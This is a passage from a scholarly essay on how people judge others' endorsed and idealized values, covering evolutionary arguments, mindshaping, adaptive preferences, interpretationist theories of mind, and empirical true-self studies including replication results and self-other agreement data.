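In *Little helpers*, from Victoria University of Wellington, Martin illustrates this kind of help with a friend who is trying to quit smoking and asks for a cigarette. The friend has two aims, one of which she would presumably stand by. But the experimenter in the cup study had only one aim and a false belief, and Benjamin, in the chocolate study, had only one expressed wish and a weak stomach. The studies show that children start helping in this way early, which fits the idea that such help was useful to our ancestors, but they do not show that young children can tell what a person like Nora endorses.

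### Endorsed values and idealized values

Selection probably had some effect on how well people judge what others endorse. People who could judge this well would have done better at choosing partners, keeping allies and making lasting agreements, because others sometimes reflected and then acted on their conclusions. The support is strongest for judgments about people one has known for years, on matters where they have already given something up for their considered view. It is weak for first impressions of strangers, and weaker still when social pressure keeps everyone's conduct in line, because a false belief about what a neighbor endorses can then last a lifetime without harming the believer. Where threats, hard bargains or relatives' reproduction were at stake, selection could favor ignoring what a person endorses, or misjudging it in a way that helps the one judging.

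The evolutionary case for an ability to know others' idealized values is much weaker. When a friend lacks one fact and will soon learn it, as with the broken cup, a good guess about what she would want is useful almost immediately. Feedback on such guesses gets weaker as the missing facts become harder to discover and the reasoning longer, and there is none for a condition such as full information. Kin selection doesn't solve this problem. It gave people some ability to see what would help a relative survive and have children, but a fully informed person may care more about other things. The sister at the shrine might still choose to stay if she knew every fact. In that case, brothers who understood her perfectly and let her stay would have had fewer nieces and nephews than brothers who dragged her home.

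## Whether attributed values are discovered or partly made

The argument from selection assumes that a person's values already exist when an observer judges them, so that the judgment can be right or wrong. Some philosophers reject this assumption. If people often come to hold the values that others ascribe to them, or if a person's wants are just those that the best interpretation of that person ascribes to them, then it may be a mistake to ask whether selection made us good at detecting values.

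### Growing into an attribution

At a birthday party, six-year-old Rosa gives her brother half her cake, mainly because he is staring at it. Her grandmother sees this and tells her she is a generous girl. This may well be false, but the grandmother believes it, so she lets Rosa hand round the sweets at the next party and praises her when everyone gets one. Rosa likes the praise and shares more often. When she hides a bag of toffees, her grandmother says "That's not like you" rather than concluding that she misjudged her, and Rosa brings out the toffees. By the age of ten, Rosa calls herself generous and feels ashamed when she isn't. The attribution is now much closer to the truth, partly because her grandmother made it.

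Matteo Mameli coined the word mindshaping in 2001 for cases like this. Huebner's review of Tadeusz Zawidzki's 2013 book *Mindshaping* describes it as a process in which ascribing a mental state to someone creates expectations that then produce the state. For example, people who expect girls to have certain feelings keep them away from toys and games meant for boys. The girls then have different experiences, which help to bring about the expected feelings.

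Expecting something *of* a person is different from forecasting that they will do it. McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, compares understanding people to playing chess. If your opponent makes a nonsensical move, you object rather than try to work out which unknown rules she is following, and the two of you settle who has gone wrong. McGeer argues that people usually treat puzzling conduct the same way, demanding an explanation or an excuse before they consider revising their view of the other person. She takes values to be desires that people think they ought to have and try to regulate themselves by. On this account, Rosa's grandmother gave her a standard, and Rosa came to hold the value by applying it to herself.

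Adults do this to one another too. In *The Folk Psychological Spiral*, Andrews (2015) imagines that Ernie talks Bert into a holiday in Bali by predicting that he will love it. If Bert does, Ernie reminds him of the prediction, and Bert is under some pressure to keep loving it. If Bert hates the heat, Ernie books an air-conditioned room and expects him to be pleased with it. Even a failed prediction leads to an explanation, which gives Bert a new expectation to live up to.

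In *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior* (1975), Miller, Brickman and Bolen tried something close to the grandmother's method on fifth graders. They repeatedly told one group of children that they were neat and tidy, told another group that they should be, and told a control group nothing. Peters (2018) reports in *The complementarity of mindshaping and mindreading* that the children told they were tidy littered far less, and the change lasted. Those told they should be tidy improved somewhat, then went back to littering as much as the control group. This is good evidence that an attribution can change conduct but weaker evidence about values, because a child may litter less for other reasons, such as wanting to please the teacher.

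These effects have limits. Peters cites a review by the psychologist Lee Jussim, who concluded that self-fulfilling expectations are real and occasionally powerful, but often modest, fragile and short-lived. In 1984 Swann and Ely found that when an observer and the person observed disagreed about what that person was like, the observer's view tended to come true only if the observer was certain and the person was not. A six-year-old is therefore easier to influence this way than Nora, who has tried nine times to quit smoking.

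### Zawidzki's evolutionary case

No other primate cooperates with unfamiliar partners on long, complicated projects as humans do, and the usual explanation is that humans are better at reading minds. In *What Is Mindshaping?*, Zawidzki (2026) doubts that mindreading alone could make this cooperation possible, because what people do depends on a very large network of beliefs and desires. The same thing may frighten one person but not another, depending on what each knows about it, so any limited stretch of behavior fits infinitely many combinations of beliefs and desires.

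Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar problem and conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from behavior. Zawidzki's theory gives a reason such assumptions might be correct. Imitation, teaching, the enforcement of norms and the stories people tell about themselves make people's minds more alike. An observer can then ignore most of the possible explanations of a person's behavior, because most people she meets have learned to find the same facts relevant and prefer the same outcomes as she does.

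Zawidzki's evolutionary story, which he outlines in The Brains Blog's *Reading Group*, starts from cooperation as the central challenge of prehistoric life. On his account, advanced mindreading could not have helped much at first, because it would have been unreliable among people whose minds differed too widely. Shaping had to come first to make our ancestors easier to read, and only then was it useful for them to ascribe complicated thoughts to one another. He rejects the story in which some of our ancestors got better at hiding their thoughts, others got better at uncovering them, and this contest continued until full mindreading emerged.

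Huebner thinks the core of this is probably true but questions how Zawidzki supports it. Zawidzki explains why cooperation remained stable by appealing to group selection, in which groups of cooperators outcompete other groups, but biologists disagree about how strong this process is. Huebner suspects that simpler learning from rewards and punishments, which humans share with many animals, could explain much of the stability.

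Suppose that Zawidzki is right. The second premise of the argument from selection, that attributions paid off mainly by predicting others' acts, would then be false, because many would have paid off by changing what others did. It might seem to follow that selection gave people a way of judging values that mostly ends in true judgments. Say that a share $a$ of attributions are true when people make them, that a share $h$ of the false ones come true as a result, and that none of the true ones lapse. The share that ends up true is

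$$a' = a + (1-a)\,h$$

But $h$ can differ between conduct and endorsement. Suppose 100 children have grandmothers who call them generous. Forty already share readily and value sharing, and the other sixty do neither. If half of the sixty start to share, 70 children now behave as their grandmothers said. If only a tenth of the sixty come to value sharing, the grandmothers are right about the values of 46. Selection would mainly have favored the change in conduct, because shared food feeds just as many relatives whether or not the child values sharing.

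Zawidzki could reply that a child who values sharing will share even when nobody is watching, so her family does not need to supervise her. This is a good reply for conduct that is hard to supervise. But where people can easily see what others do, they can conform to an expectation all their lives without coming to endorse it.

### How much reading does shaping require?

Zawidzki's case depends on the claim that mindreading is too hard without prior shaping, which Pierre Jacob denies in Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?*. Jacob discusses a test in which a puppet called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Another puppet, Anne, moves the marble to a box, and the experimenter asks a child where Sally will look. The accepted answer is the basket. Zawidzki points out that someone might have told Sally about the move, and he thinks a child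 who had really mastered the concept of belief would hesitate. Jacob thinks this standard is too high. People with reliable eyesight are entitled to trust it even if they could not defend that trust against a skeptic, and a child may be entitled to her judgment about Sally in the same way.

That seems right about the marble. But this kind of entitlement depends on the faculty being reliable, and the dispute is about whether people judge endorsed values reliably. Jacob's reply therefore weakens Zawidzki's argument that shaping had to come first, but it gives us no new reason to trust what Ben or Clara thinks about Ana.

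Peters accepts that attributions shape people but argues that effective shaping depends on mindreading as much as mindreading depends on shaping. He imagines a mother, Jane, who wants her son Tom to be a gifted pianist. If Tom can tell that she only wishes he were gifted, he expects her to be less disappointed when he plays badly, and her words affect him less. They work better if she is convinced that he is already gifted and he notices her conviction. Because people can't form convictions at will, Jane needs something that looks to her like evidence of Tom's gift. Tom also needs some ability to tell what she believes. Peters sees the same pattern in the littering study, where telling people they were tidy worked better than telling them they should be.

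One response is to treat an attribution as a commitment to making it true. This makes sense when people describe themselves, since Rosa can decide to act as a generous person would. It works less well for the grandmother, who doesn't control what Rosa does, and Peters quotes McGeer herself on the limits of what one person can make true of another. Zawidzki now says the main challenge to his theory is a version of this problem, which is to explain how people could shape one another to meet expectations before they could read one another reliably.

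If Peters is right, shaping works well only when people already have some capacity for detecting minds, which partly restores the appeal to evolution. But in the examples, shaping depends on the observer's conviction rather than accuracy. Rosa's grandmother gets her result by being sure, and she would have got it just as well if she had misread what happened with the cake. So if attributions were useful because they shaped people, selection may have favored observers who were more confident than their evidence justified. Such observers would be badly calibrated about strangers and anyone else they could not influence.

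### Whether an instilled value is one's own

In another of Peters's examples, a cabinetmaker named Will wrongly believes that his sixteen-year-old son, Ron, wants to follow him into the trade. Will gives Ron a plane and a chisel for his birthday, teaches him to use them and praises his efforts. Ron enjoys the attention, practices hard to keep it, and gradually comes to want to be a cabinetmaker. The example leaves open whether Ron endorses this desire or his father merely instilled it.

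Philosophers have debated a related question, called the problem of adaptive preferences. Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's preference adapts to what he can get without his noticing. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to be content with what is possible. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in India for less than the men earned and accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum thinks such acceptance is a poor guide to what people are owed, and she judges their situation by a list of things everyone should be able to do and be.

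Since endorsing a value means standing by it on reflection, a value can qualify even if someone else instilled it. Otherwise, hardly anyone's values would qualify. Kahane's point about beliefs, that an accidental origin matters less if the person later finds good reasons, applies to values too. In his work on autonomy, John Christman adds the condition that people should not feel alienated from a desire when they consider how they came to have it. An observer could test this by telling Ron that his father was wrong about him at sixteen. Ron might laugh and go on planing, but if he feels tricked and puts the plane down, that is a sign that he didn't endorse the trade.

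The test is less informative when the upbringing that shaped a person's preference also shaped the standards she uses to reflect on it. Suppose that a girl's family has always told her that good daughters don't care for school. She thinks it over calmly, learns how her family influenced her, and approves of the influence, because she was also taught that good daughters approve of their families. By the definition, she endorses staying at home. An observer who says she doesn't really value this has to appeal to her idealized values or, like Nussbaum, to an independent view of what is good for people.

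In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader warns outsiders against diagnosing adaptive preferences hastily. She proposes looking for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that the person would probably give up in better ones. She also points out that women who comply with an unjust custom may be making the best bargain open to them without approving of it. If the daughter complies while saving for a bus ticket, an observer who takes her compliance for endorsement is simply mistaken about what she endorses.

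Mindshaping can therefore make attributions of endorsed values true, which explains why they might be true more often within a community than outside it. But it can also do this for attributions that people would rather were false. A family that tells its daughter what she values can end up right about her because she never had much chance to value anything else.

### When interpretation makes the facts

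Rosa's grandmother changed Rosa over several years. Daniel Dennett, Donald Davidson and David Lewis think that what a person wants is tied to how an ideal interpreter would make sense of that person. This is a different kind of claim because it doesn't require anyone to change the person.

Dennett's version begins with a method of prediction he called the intentional stance. You treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want given its purpose, and expect it to act accordingly. For Dennett, to be an agent with beliefs and wants is simply to be something whose behavior this method reliably predicts. Davidson imagined an interpreter who begins with no knowledge of a speaker's language or attitudes and can make progress only by assuming that the speaker is largely consistent and right. He held that what a fully informed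 interpreter could learn about the speaker's beliefs is all there is to learn about them. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis asked how the physical facts about a man called Karl settle what Karl believes, wants and means. He answered with a set of constraints, roughly that Karl's attitudes must make sense of what he does and must be ones that someone with his life history could reasonably have.

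Armstrong takes a more radical position in *preferences as an instinctive stance*. A commenter, Veedrac, had suggested that simplicity might still distinguish a person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who pursues bad outcomes and reliably fails. Armstrong replied that "Agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation that someone chooses for a purpose, not a fact about the world. It feels like a fact because people instinctively interpret one another in the same way. He compares it to the thought that Thor is angry, which comes to us more easily than electromagnetism although it is far more complicated. An AI that predicted human behavior perfectly might conclude that humans are fully rational, and he thinks it would not be wrong.

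If Armstrong is right, two observers who agree about everything a person would do and say, and disagree only about her values, are not disagreeing about any fact. Natural selection can't have failed to make one of them right, because there is nothing for either to be right about. For the same reason, this doesn't help anyone who appealed to evolution to show that attributions of values are true.

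Dennett, Davidson and Lewis accept that attributions can be true, but they tie truth to the best interpretation of all the evidence. Ben formed his impression of Ana over the garden fence, from only part of that evidence. Even if a person's values consist in what an ideal interpreter would ascribe, we still need to know how close ordinary people come to that ideal, and the argument from selection applies to that question too.

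### Ron gives up the workshop

People sometimes find that they were wrong about their own values, and any account of values has to allow for this. Suppose Ron became a cabinetmaker, and for twenty years he and everyone who knew him would have said he valued the craft. Two years after his father's death, he notices that he has hardly done any woodworking. He remembers that he used to find errands to run whenever his father was away. He concludes that he valued his father's company and never cared much about furniture.

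If Ron's values were whatever people agreed they were, he would have valued the craft and then stopped valuing it. But Ron thinks he has discovered something, and he has evidence for it. The interpretive views are compatible with this discovery, because the best interpretation accounts for his whole life, which included the errands all along, even though his friends hadn't connected them.

Ron's case is harder for McGeer. She holds that when people's words and deeds don't match, they should bring them back into line with shared norms rather than try to observe their own minds more accurately. This makes sense for someone who professes kindness but shouts at waiters. But Ron could restore the match either by going back to the bench or by admitting that he doesn't care for it, and only the admission would correct the mistake he thinks he made.

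Defenders of mindshaping can accept that such mistakes occur. Westfall argues in *Mindshaping and Constructing Kinds* that things people make through shared practices, such as money, are as real as anything else, and that people can be wrong about them. Society determines what counts as money, yet a shopkeeper can still mistake a forged note for a real one. Westfall uses this point against one reading of the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of emotion, on which thinking you are sad is enough for you to be sad, so you could never be wrong about it. By the same reasoning, a community might determine what counts as endorsing a craft and still be wrong about whether Ron does for twenty years.

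### The lawyer on the motorcycle

Communities also interpret people differently. Joan Miller's 1984 study compared how people in Chicago and in the Indian city of Mysore explain conduct. The youngest children, who were eight, gave similar explanations in both cities. The difference in how much people cited character or circumstances grew with age, which suggests that people learn this part of interpretation from those around them.

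In one incident, a lawyer was on his way to court by motorcycle when his passenger was hurt. He left the passenger at a hospital and went on to court, and the passenger died. The participant in Mysore who told the story thought the lawyer had acted wrongly, but explained that he had a duty to his client and that the injury might not have looked serious. Americans who heard it were more inclined to call the lawyer irresponsible or too ambitious.

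If shared interpretation makes attributions true, we need to know whose interpretation counts. On McGeer's account, people understand one another best when they regulate themselves by the same norms, so the lawyer's own community is in a better position to interpret him, and the Americans can be wrong. This is a better answer than saying that he values his career for interpreters in Chicago and his duty for interpreters in Mysore, because he is one man and presumably has his own view of what he values. But McGeer's account also means that a man who privately rejected the local idea of professional duty could be misread by everyone he had ever met.

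Much of the disagreement is also about ordinary facts. If the lawyer left because he had to be in court, he would probably have stayed on a free afternoon, whereas if he cares little about injured people, he would have found something else to do. An interpreter with enough evidence could therefore reject one of these explanations without deciding whether preferences are facts.

### Two friends on a hillside

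Sometimes two interpretations would fit all possible evidence equally well. Lewis thought this could be a sign of missing constraints. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he wrote that if an interpretation only had to fit what people do, it could credit them with absurd wants, such as wanting a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case wanting a life that lasts an even number of weeks. He ruled these out by making reasonableness part of what it is to have wants. This also rules out the reversed reading of Alice, on which she wants to avoid the café. Armstrong calls this kind of assumption normative, and he thinks people bring it to the evidence, whereas Lewis thinks it is part of the nature of wanting.

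Reasonableness won't always decide between two readings of a person's values, though. Suppose Lena has lived alone on a hillside for thirty years. One friend thinks she endorses solitude but is too modest to praise it, and would leave her in peace. Another thinks she endorses company but is afraid of it, and would visit every Sunday. Both wants are reasonable. Suppose also that everything Lena does, and everything she would do or say in any situation, fits both readings equally well.

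Dennett accepted in *Real Patterns* (1991) that two interpretations of a person could differ substantially with no deeper fact to show which was right. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same temperatures in different numbers. Friends who only want to predict what Lena will do can use either interpretation. But a friend who wants to give her more of what she values is like someone told to keep a room at 20 degrees, who needs to know which scale the instructions use. Lewis would not have accepted a tie between interpretations. He wrote that if anyone proved that all the known constraints allowed two perfect solutions, this would show that we had not yet found all the constraints.

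Perhaps he was right, and facts about how Lena feels on a Sunday evening would settle which reading is correct even if they never showed in her conduct. Her values would then depend on something that can't be observed in her behavior, and the original worry about selection would return. If there are no such facts, neither friend is mistaken about her, but one of them will still act on a reading by visiting her. They can't choose between the readings by asking which would serve her better, because the answer depends on which reading they accept. Each friend is likely to rely on a sense of what a reasonable person would want, so the one who can't imagine choosing to spend thirty years alone will be the one who visits.

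## How observers' own morals enter their judgments of another's true self

Psychologists have studied how observers like Lena's friends draw on their own ideals when they judge someone else. To do this, they ask people about the true self, the everyday idea of who someone really is, deep down. In *The True Self*, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman distinguish it from the self in general, which includes everything about a person, even whims. An addict's wish to use drugs and wish to stay sober are both part of the addict's self, but people tend to think only one is authentic.

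An observer who says that Nora's true self wants to quit smoking is judging which of her conflicting motives is really her own. Frankfurt and Watson were trying to answer the same question, and judgments about the true self are the closest thing psychologists have measured to judgments about what a person endorses. The two still differ, because people may include in Nora's true self an emotion, a talent or a desire that she would reject on reflection. They also tend to think of the true self as a fixed essence that can stay hidden for years. Nora could endorse quitting at forty and smoking at sixty, but someone who believes in true selves would want to know which of the two reflected her true self all along.

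### Changes for better and for worse

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) gave 130 participants short stories about people whose behavior had changed. For instance, some read that Omar used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect, while others read the reverse. Everyone also read about neutral changes, such as a switch between PCs and Macs. Participants said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from society, or from neither. They also rated how true the person now was to the deepest aspects of his being. They attributed improvements to the true self more than they did deteriorations.

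A second study asked 201 liberals and conservatives about personal changes that one side would welcome more than the other. In the changes liberals would favor, a sexist came to believe in equality and someone who denied global warming began to support the environment. In the changes conservatives would favor, an atheist became religious and a promiscuous person became monogamous. Each side was more likely to see a person's true self emerging in the changes it approved of.

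Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans. Theirs was a registered report, so reviewers approved the hypotheses and the analysis before anyone collected data. The main measure of effect size is partial eta squared:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{\text{variation due to the effect}}{\text{variation due to the effect} + \text{unexplained variation}}$$

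A value of 0.20 means that the effect accounts for a fifth of the variation in people's answers that the other effects in the design don't explain. The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Effect | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Good, bad or neutral change, choice between true and surface self | 0.39 (0.25 to 0.51) | 0.20 (0.16 to 0.23) |
| Good, bad or neutral change, nine-point rating | 0.33 (0.19 to 0.45) | 0.22 (0.15 to 0.25) |
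| Observer's politics combined with the politics of the change | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.11) | 0.35 (0.29 to 0.41) |

The first two effects shrank, as effects from small samples often do, but they are still large. On the nine-point scale, changes for the better averaged 6.81 and changes for the worse 5.23. Both averages are above the middle of the scale, so people did not generally deny that a change for the worse could express the true self. In one story, 59 percent attributed a boss's change for the worse to the true self, while only 44 percent did so for a boss's change for the better, although the better boss still scored slightly higher on the nine-point scale. People also attributed good and bad changes to the surface self about equally, with ratings of 47 and 48 on a separate scale from 0 to 100.

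The political effect was more than eight times as large as in the original study. Liberals rated the liberal changes 6.11 and the conservative ones 4.89, while conservatives rated them 5.57 and 6.63. The original estimate was imprecise, which explains part of the difference, but even the top of its interval is well below the bottom of the new one. The original study also made everyone choose between "liberal" and "conservative", whereas Lee and Feldman let people call themselves independent or something else, which left two groups with firmer views. The 160 independents rated both kinds of change about equally, and dividing them evenly between the groups would narrow the gap by only about a fifth, so the change in answer options can't explain much of the difference. American politics may also have become more divided by 2022, when the new study ran, but neither study could test that.

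### Mark's seminar

In a change of heart, the old self and the new one take turns. The third study by Newman, Bloom and Knobe, which Lee and Feldman did not repeat, put the conflict inside one man at one time. Mark is an evangelical Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong and runs a seminar on resisting same-sex attraction. He is himself attracted to men, and says so openly. Other participants read about a secular Mark who believes that homosexuality is perfectly acceptable and coaches people to overcome their negative feelings about it, but has such feelings himself. Faraci and Shoemaker, in *Good Selves, True Selves*, give the percentages, some of them approximate:

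| Observers | Mark's feelings | Only his feelings are his true self | Feelings and beliefs both are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Attraction to men | 57 | 30 |
| Conservatives | Attraction to men | 26 | 42 |
| Liberals | Dislike of same-sex couples | 38 | 43 |
| Conservatives | Dislike of same-sex couples | 68 | 20 |

On Watson's account, what Mark calmly believes to be right is the best guide to his values. Yet at most 13 percent of liberals and 32 percent of conservatives could have said that only the evangelical's belief, and not his feelings, belonged to his true self. Both groups favored feelings over beliefs more than Watson would, and each did so most when it preferred those feelings to the beliefs.

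Suppose the question has a factual answer, as it would if it were about what a real Mark would stand by. He can't both stand by his attraction and reject it, so if one observer says he would stand by it and another says he would reject it, at most one is right. If he is torn, both are wrong. By a rough estimate from the table, most of an audience with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives would be wrong about the evangelical Mark whatever the answer. About 58 percent would be wrong if only his feelings were his true self, 64 percent if both his feelings and his beliefs were, and more than that on any other answer.

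### Values, happiness and weakness of will

Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, asked directly what a man values, which might draw more careful answers than the odd phrase "true self". Their 54 undergraduates each read about one of two men called Jim. The first believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull toward discrimination, acts on it, and wishes he could stop. The second believes in advancing his own race and feels an equally unwelcome pull toward equality. Participants were more willing to agree that the second Jim actually values equality than that the first actually values discrimination, with average ratings of 4.41 and 6.63 on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement).

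Neither version of Jim endorses his pull, so by the definition used here the students should have given the same answer about what each one valued. They rated what each man felt and believed almost the same, so they had not misread the stories. But they differed in how much they attributed each man's pull to his true self, and this difference statistically accounted for part of the gap in their judgments of what he valued.

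The same pattern appeared for happiness. Participants rated a contented mother happier than an equally contented woman who neglects her old friends to chase celebrities. Across four such pairs, the people living well averaged 6.25 out of 7 and the people living badly averaged 5.21. Participants suspected that the people living badly felt different deep down. In another experiment, participants judged an assassin weak-willed if he resolved to quit and then killed for money, but not if he resolved to go on killing and then couldn't bring himself to do it. They mostly disagreed that either man had acted against his true self. They disagreed slightly less about the one who killed, so the tendency to see a good true self was weak in this case.

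These analyses show only that the judgments are correlated. To test for causation, Newman and colleagues told 570 people in advance that the man in the story was either fundamentally good or fundamentally evil. On average, this shifted their later judgments in the expected direction. The shift was about half a standard deviation for happiness but only a tenth for what the man values, which matters most here. With about 70 people in each group, a shift that small can't be distinguished from zero. Observers' morals may therefore affect their judgments of what someone values through something other than a belief about the true self.

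### The misanthropes' forecast

Even people who distrust others seem to think well of true selves, at least in the United States. In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues gave stories like Omar's to 280 Americans. Some predicted whether a reformed character would relapse, and others judged whether his reform reflected his true self. All of them then completed a questionnaire on how much they distrusted people in general. More misanthropic participants were more likely to expect a relapse, but misanthropy made no detectable difference to judgments of the true self. Even the most misanthropic participants rated improvements as more reflective of the true self than deteriorations, at 5.92 versus 4.10 out of 9.

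This bears on the appeal to evolution. A misanthrope and an optimist can make different forecasts about Omar and still agree about his true self. If Omar relapses, both can say that he has strayed from who he really is. Failed predictions will do little to correct a judgment this loosely tied to what people expect to happen.

In a second study, the researchers put the stories of moral change to Americans and to university students in Colombia, Singapore and Russia. Americans attributed improvements to the true self more often than the others did, but the gap between improvements and deteriorations was about the same in all four countries. The students had grown up with different religions and economies, but all had been to university. Nina Strohminger grants in her response that rural populations may differ.

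### A belief that people are good at bottom

The simplest explanation is that people believe everyone is good deep down and judge what is good by their own morals. Strohminger and colleagues connect this with a general tendency to think that things have hidden essences. People also think that nations, rock bands and scientific papers keep more of their identity when they improve than when they get worse, and it is hard to see what anyone would gain from believing that all scientific papers are good deep down. If the tendency is that general, it did not come from learning about human beings in particular.

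When Lee and Feldman asked directly, people rated the average person's true self 72 out of 100 for goodness and 27 for badness. But the strength of this belief only weakly predicted how they judged the stories. The highest correlation was 0.28, which corresponds to about 8 percent of the variation in those judgments.

Faraci and Shoemaker offer a more limited account, in which people give others the benefit of the doubt when an outside cause is available. Their participants judged Tom, a racist who spits on a black man who has fallen. They thought this expressed Tom's true self less if he had grown up on an isolated island where everyone taught him racism than if he had been taught to respect all people and chose racism as an adult. That is a sensible use of evidence, but people seem to look for outside causes mainly when they disapprove. In *When do circumstances excuse?*, Cullen told 403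 Americans about Mark, who believes he must stay celibate but has sex with his friend Bill after a fight with his father and a shared bottle of wine. The more participants disapproved of homosexuality, the more they attributed the sex to circumstances such as the fight (a correlation of 0.45).

In the International Cognition & Culture Institute's *"True self" Journal Club General Discussion*, the anthropologist Paulo Sousa speculates that people evolved to think well of everyone's true self because doing so makes cooperation easier. Radu Umbres replies that natural selection should have worked strongly against this tendency if it led people to trust cheats. Dan Sperber points out that participants in these experiments are not choosing partners and lose nothing by being too trusting. Outside the laboratory, people watch for hypocrites, whose good conduct hides something worse. If Sousa is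 right, the belief could have helped people cooperate whether or not it was true.

An observer who thinks everyone is good deep down will be right about exactly those people who are good by that observer's standards. The belief can't help the observer distinguish one person from another, which is most of what judging people's values requires.

### Projection

People may instead ascribe their own values to others, whether or not they consider those values moral. Strohminger and colleagues propose that observers see whatever they themselves value as part of another person's true self. Their best evidence is that people who score high on psychopathy, and presumably care less about morality, give it less weight when they judge whether someone is still the same person. Researchers can also measure this projection directly by comparing the values people attribute to others with the values they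 report holding themselves.

How reliable projection is depends on how widely people share the value. Suppose that a share $q$ of a population endorses it, the rest reject it, and everyone projects. A randomly chosen observer is then right about a randomly chosen person with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If 90 percent of people endorse a value, observers who assume others share their own view are right 82 percent of the time on average. Those in the majority are right 90 percent of the time, and those in the minority 10 percent. Overall accuracy would be higher if everyone guessed the majority view. If the population is evenly split, as Americans roughly are on some of the political items, projection is no more accurate than a coin flip.

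### A sound guess about reflective people

Ascribing your own morals to a stranger may be reasonable. Brent Strickland argues, in the International Cognition & Culture Institute's *Is there really no such thing as the true self?*, that "true self" may refer to something real, namely the desires whose fulfillment would make a person's life meaningful. An observer who knows little about someone else's deepest moral sense may have no better guide to it than their own. Relying on it could be sensible even when the other person loudly professes the opposite, because people often act against what they care about most. As evidence, Strickland cites a nurse's account of dying people who wished they had worked less and spent more time with friends and family. Strohminger is partly open to this view, allowing that people's sense of their *own* true selves may well reflect their personal values once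 onlookers' projections are discounted.

A related argument starts from Michael Smith's expectation that fully rational people would agree. If you are confident that cruelty is wrong and think reflection leads people toward the truth, you should expect a cruel man to give up cruelty if he thought about it well enough. On this reading, observers' judgments of another's true self are reliable if their own morals are right and reflection does lead people toward the truth.

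That guess may be reasonable for cruelty, but it is much less reliable for Mark, because a liberal and a conservative can both reason this way and reach opposite conclusions about him, each reasonable given their starting views. The regrets of the dying don't help here either, since they concern overwork and neglected friends, on which liberals and conservatives mostly agree. The stories about moral change also gave participants a reason to rely less on their own views, since they began by describing the person as different from the reader in almost every way. If people were guessing at what most others would accept, their ratings should have followed their sense of social norms, but in Lee and Feldman's data the overall correlations between the two were 0.21 at most.

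Cullen's study also counts against this reading. To check that participants had understood the story, Cullen asked whether Mark would feel proud or ashamed when he reflected on the night with Bill the next day. About 90 percent passed the checks, so they evidently expected shame. Yet the better they thought of homosexuality, the more they agreed that the night showed who Mark most truly is. They could expect him to feel ashamed on reflection and still think the night expressed his true self. A defender could answer that one morning is too little reflection, and that Mark would change his mind with more experience and less fear. That may be so, but participants would then be guessing at his idealized values, and nobody in these studies could have checked that guess.

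### A partly evaluative idea

Another possibility is that "this is his true self" is partly a value judgment. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes Joshua Knobe's suggestion that the ordinary idea involves a judgment about "what sorts of lives are really worth living". "True scientist" seems to work similarly, both describing someone and setting a standard. On this reading, the liberal and the conservative may agree about everything Mark feels, believes and would conclude, but disagree about whether a gay life is a good one. If one of them is wrong, they are then wrong about ethics rather than about Mark.

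This explains the expected shame better than the other readings do, but it explains the judgments of happiness less convincingly. People thought a man living a wicked life was happier when they had read that he was fundamentally evil than when they had read that he was fundamentally good. This suggests they were trying to work out how he felt, because if "happy" only expressed approval, they should have refused to apply it to a wicked man enjoying a wicked life.

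On the evaluative reading, observers aren't making a factual mistake, but their judgments are poor evidence of what anyone endorses. The students who said that the racist Jim actually values equality may have meant partly that valuing equality is the better side of him. A listener who thought they meant that Jim endorses equality would expect him to welcome help in following his pull toward it, but in the story he wants to be rid of that pull.

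Knobe's example was Mark Pierpont, a real man who had tried to leave his homosexuality behind. Two friends might both urge him to be true to himself, but one could mean that he should accept his desires and the other that he should keep resisting them. Noah Millman, also quoted in The Dish, bets that Pierpont himself would choose neither, because he would see his real self as the one in conflict.

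## How accurately people judge others' values and considered wishes

In most experiments on the true self, participants judged strangers in short stories. Friends and spouses have years of evidence about each other, and researchers can check their judgments by asking the people they judged. Because those answers are self-reports, high agreement shows that an observer knows what someone would say they value or want. Whether the observer also knows what that person endorses depends on how well people know themselves.

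### Friends and spouses on each other's values

Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*, compared people's reports of their own values with reports by others who knew them well. The median correlation between the two was 0.47 for four broad groups of values, such as openness to change; 0.50 for six groups of values specific to the culture; and 0.51 for the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion.

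A correlation of 0 means that the two reports are unrelated, and 1 means that they match perfectly. To get a feeling for the values in between, take two people at random, each with a friend who rates them. If the scores follow a bell curve, the person whose friend gives the higher rating also gives herself the higher rating with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For $r = 0.47$ this is 66 percent, where guessing would give 50.

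Part of the shortfall comes from the questionnaires, since the same person answers somewhat differently on another day. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the correlation by $\sqrt{\text{rel}_1 \times \text{rel}_2}$, where the two terms measure how consistent each set of reports is. If both are 0.7, a correlation of 0.47 becomes 0.67. After such a correction, the medians were all above 0.65, and Dobewall and colleagues concluded that people judge the values of others they know well "with remarkable accuracy". That seems a little generous, because correcting for noise in the friend's answers treats her as more consistent than she is. A friend who would judge Nora differently next week is to that extent a poor judge of Nora. Still, friends clearly know something about each other's broad values, about as much as they know about each other's personalities.

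Correlations also don't measure errors that everyone makes in the same direction. If every friend rated everyone's values a point too high, the correlation would stay the same. *Overestimating the Valuations and Preferences of Others* (Jung, Moon and Nelson, 2020) reports 12 studies with 17,594 participants, which found that people overestimate how much others value and prefer things.

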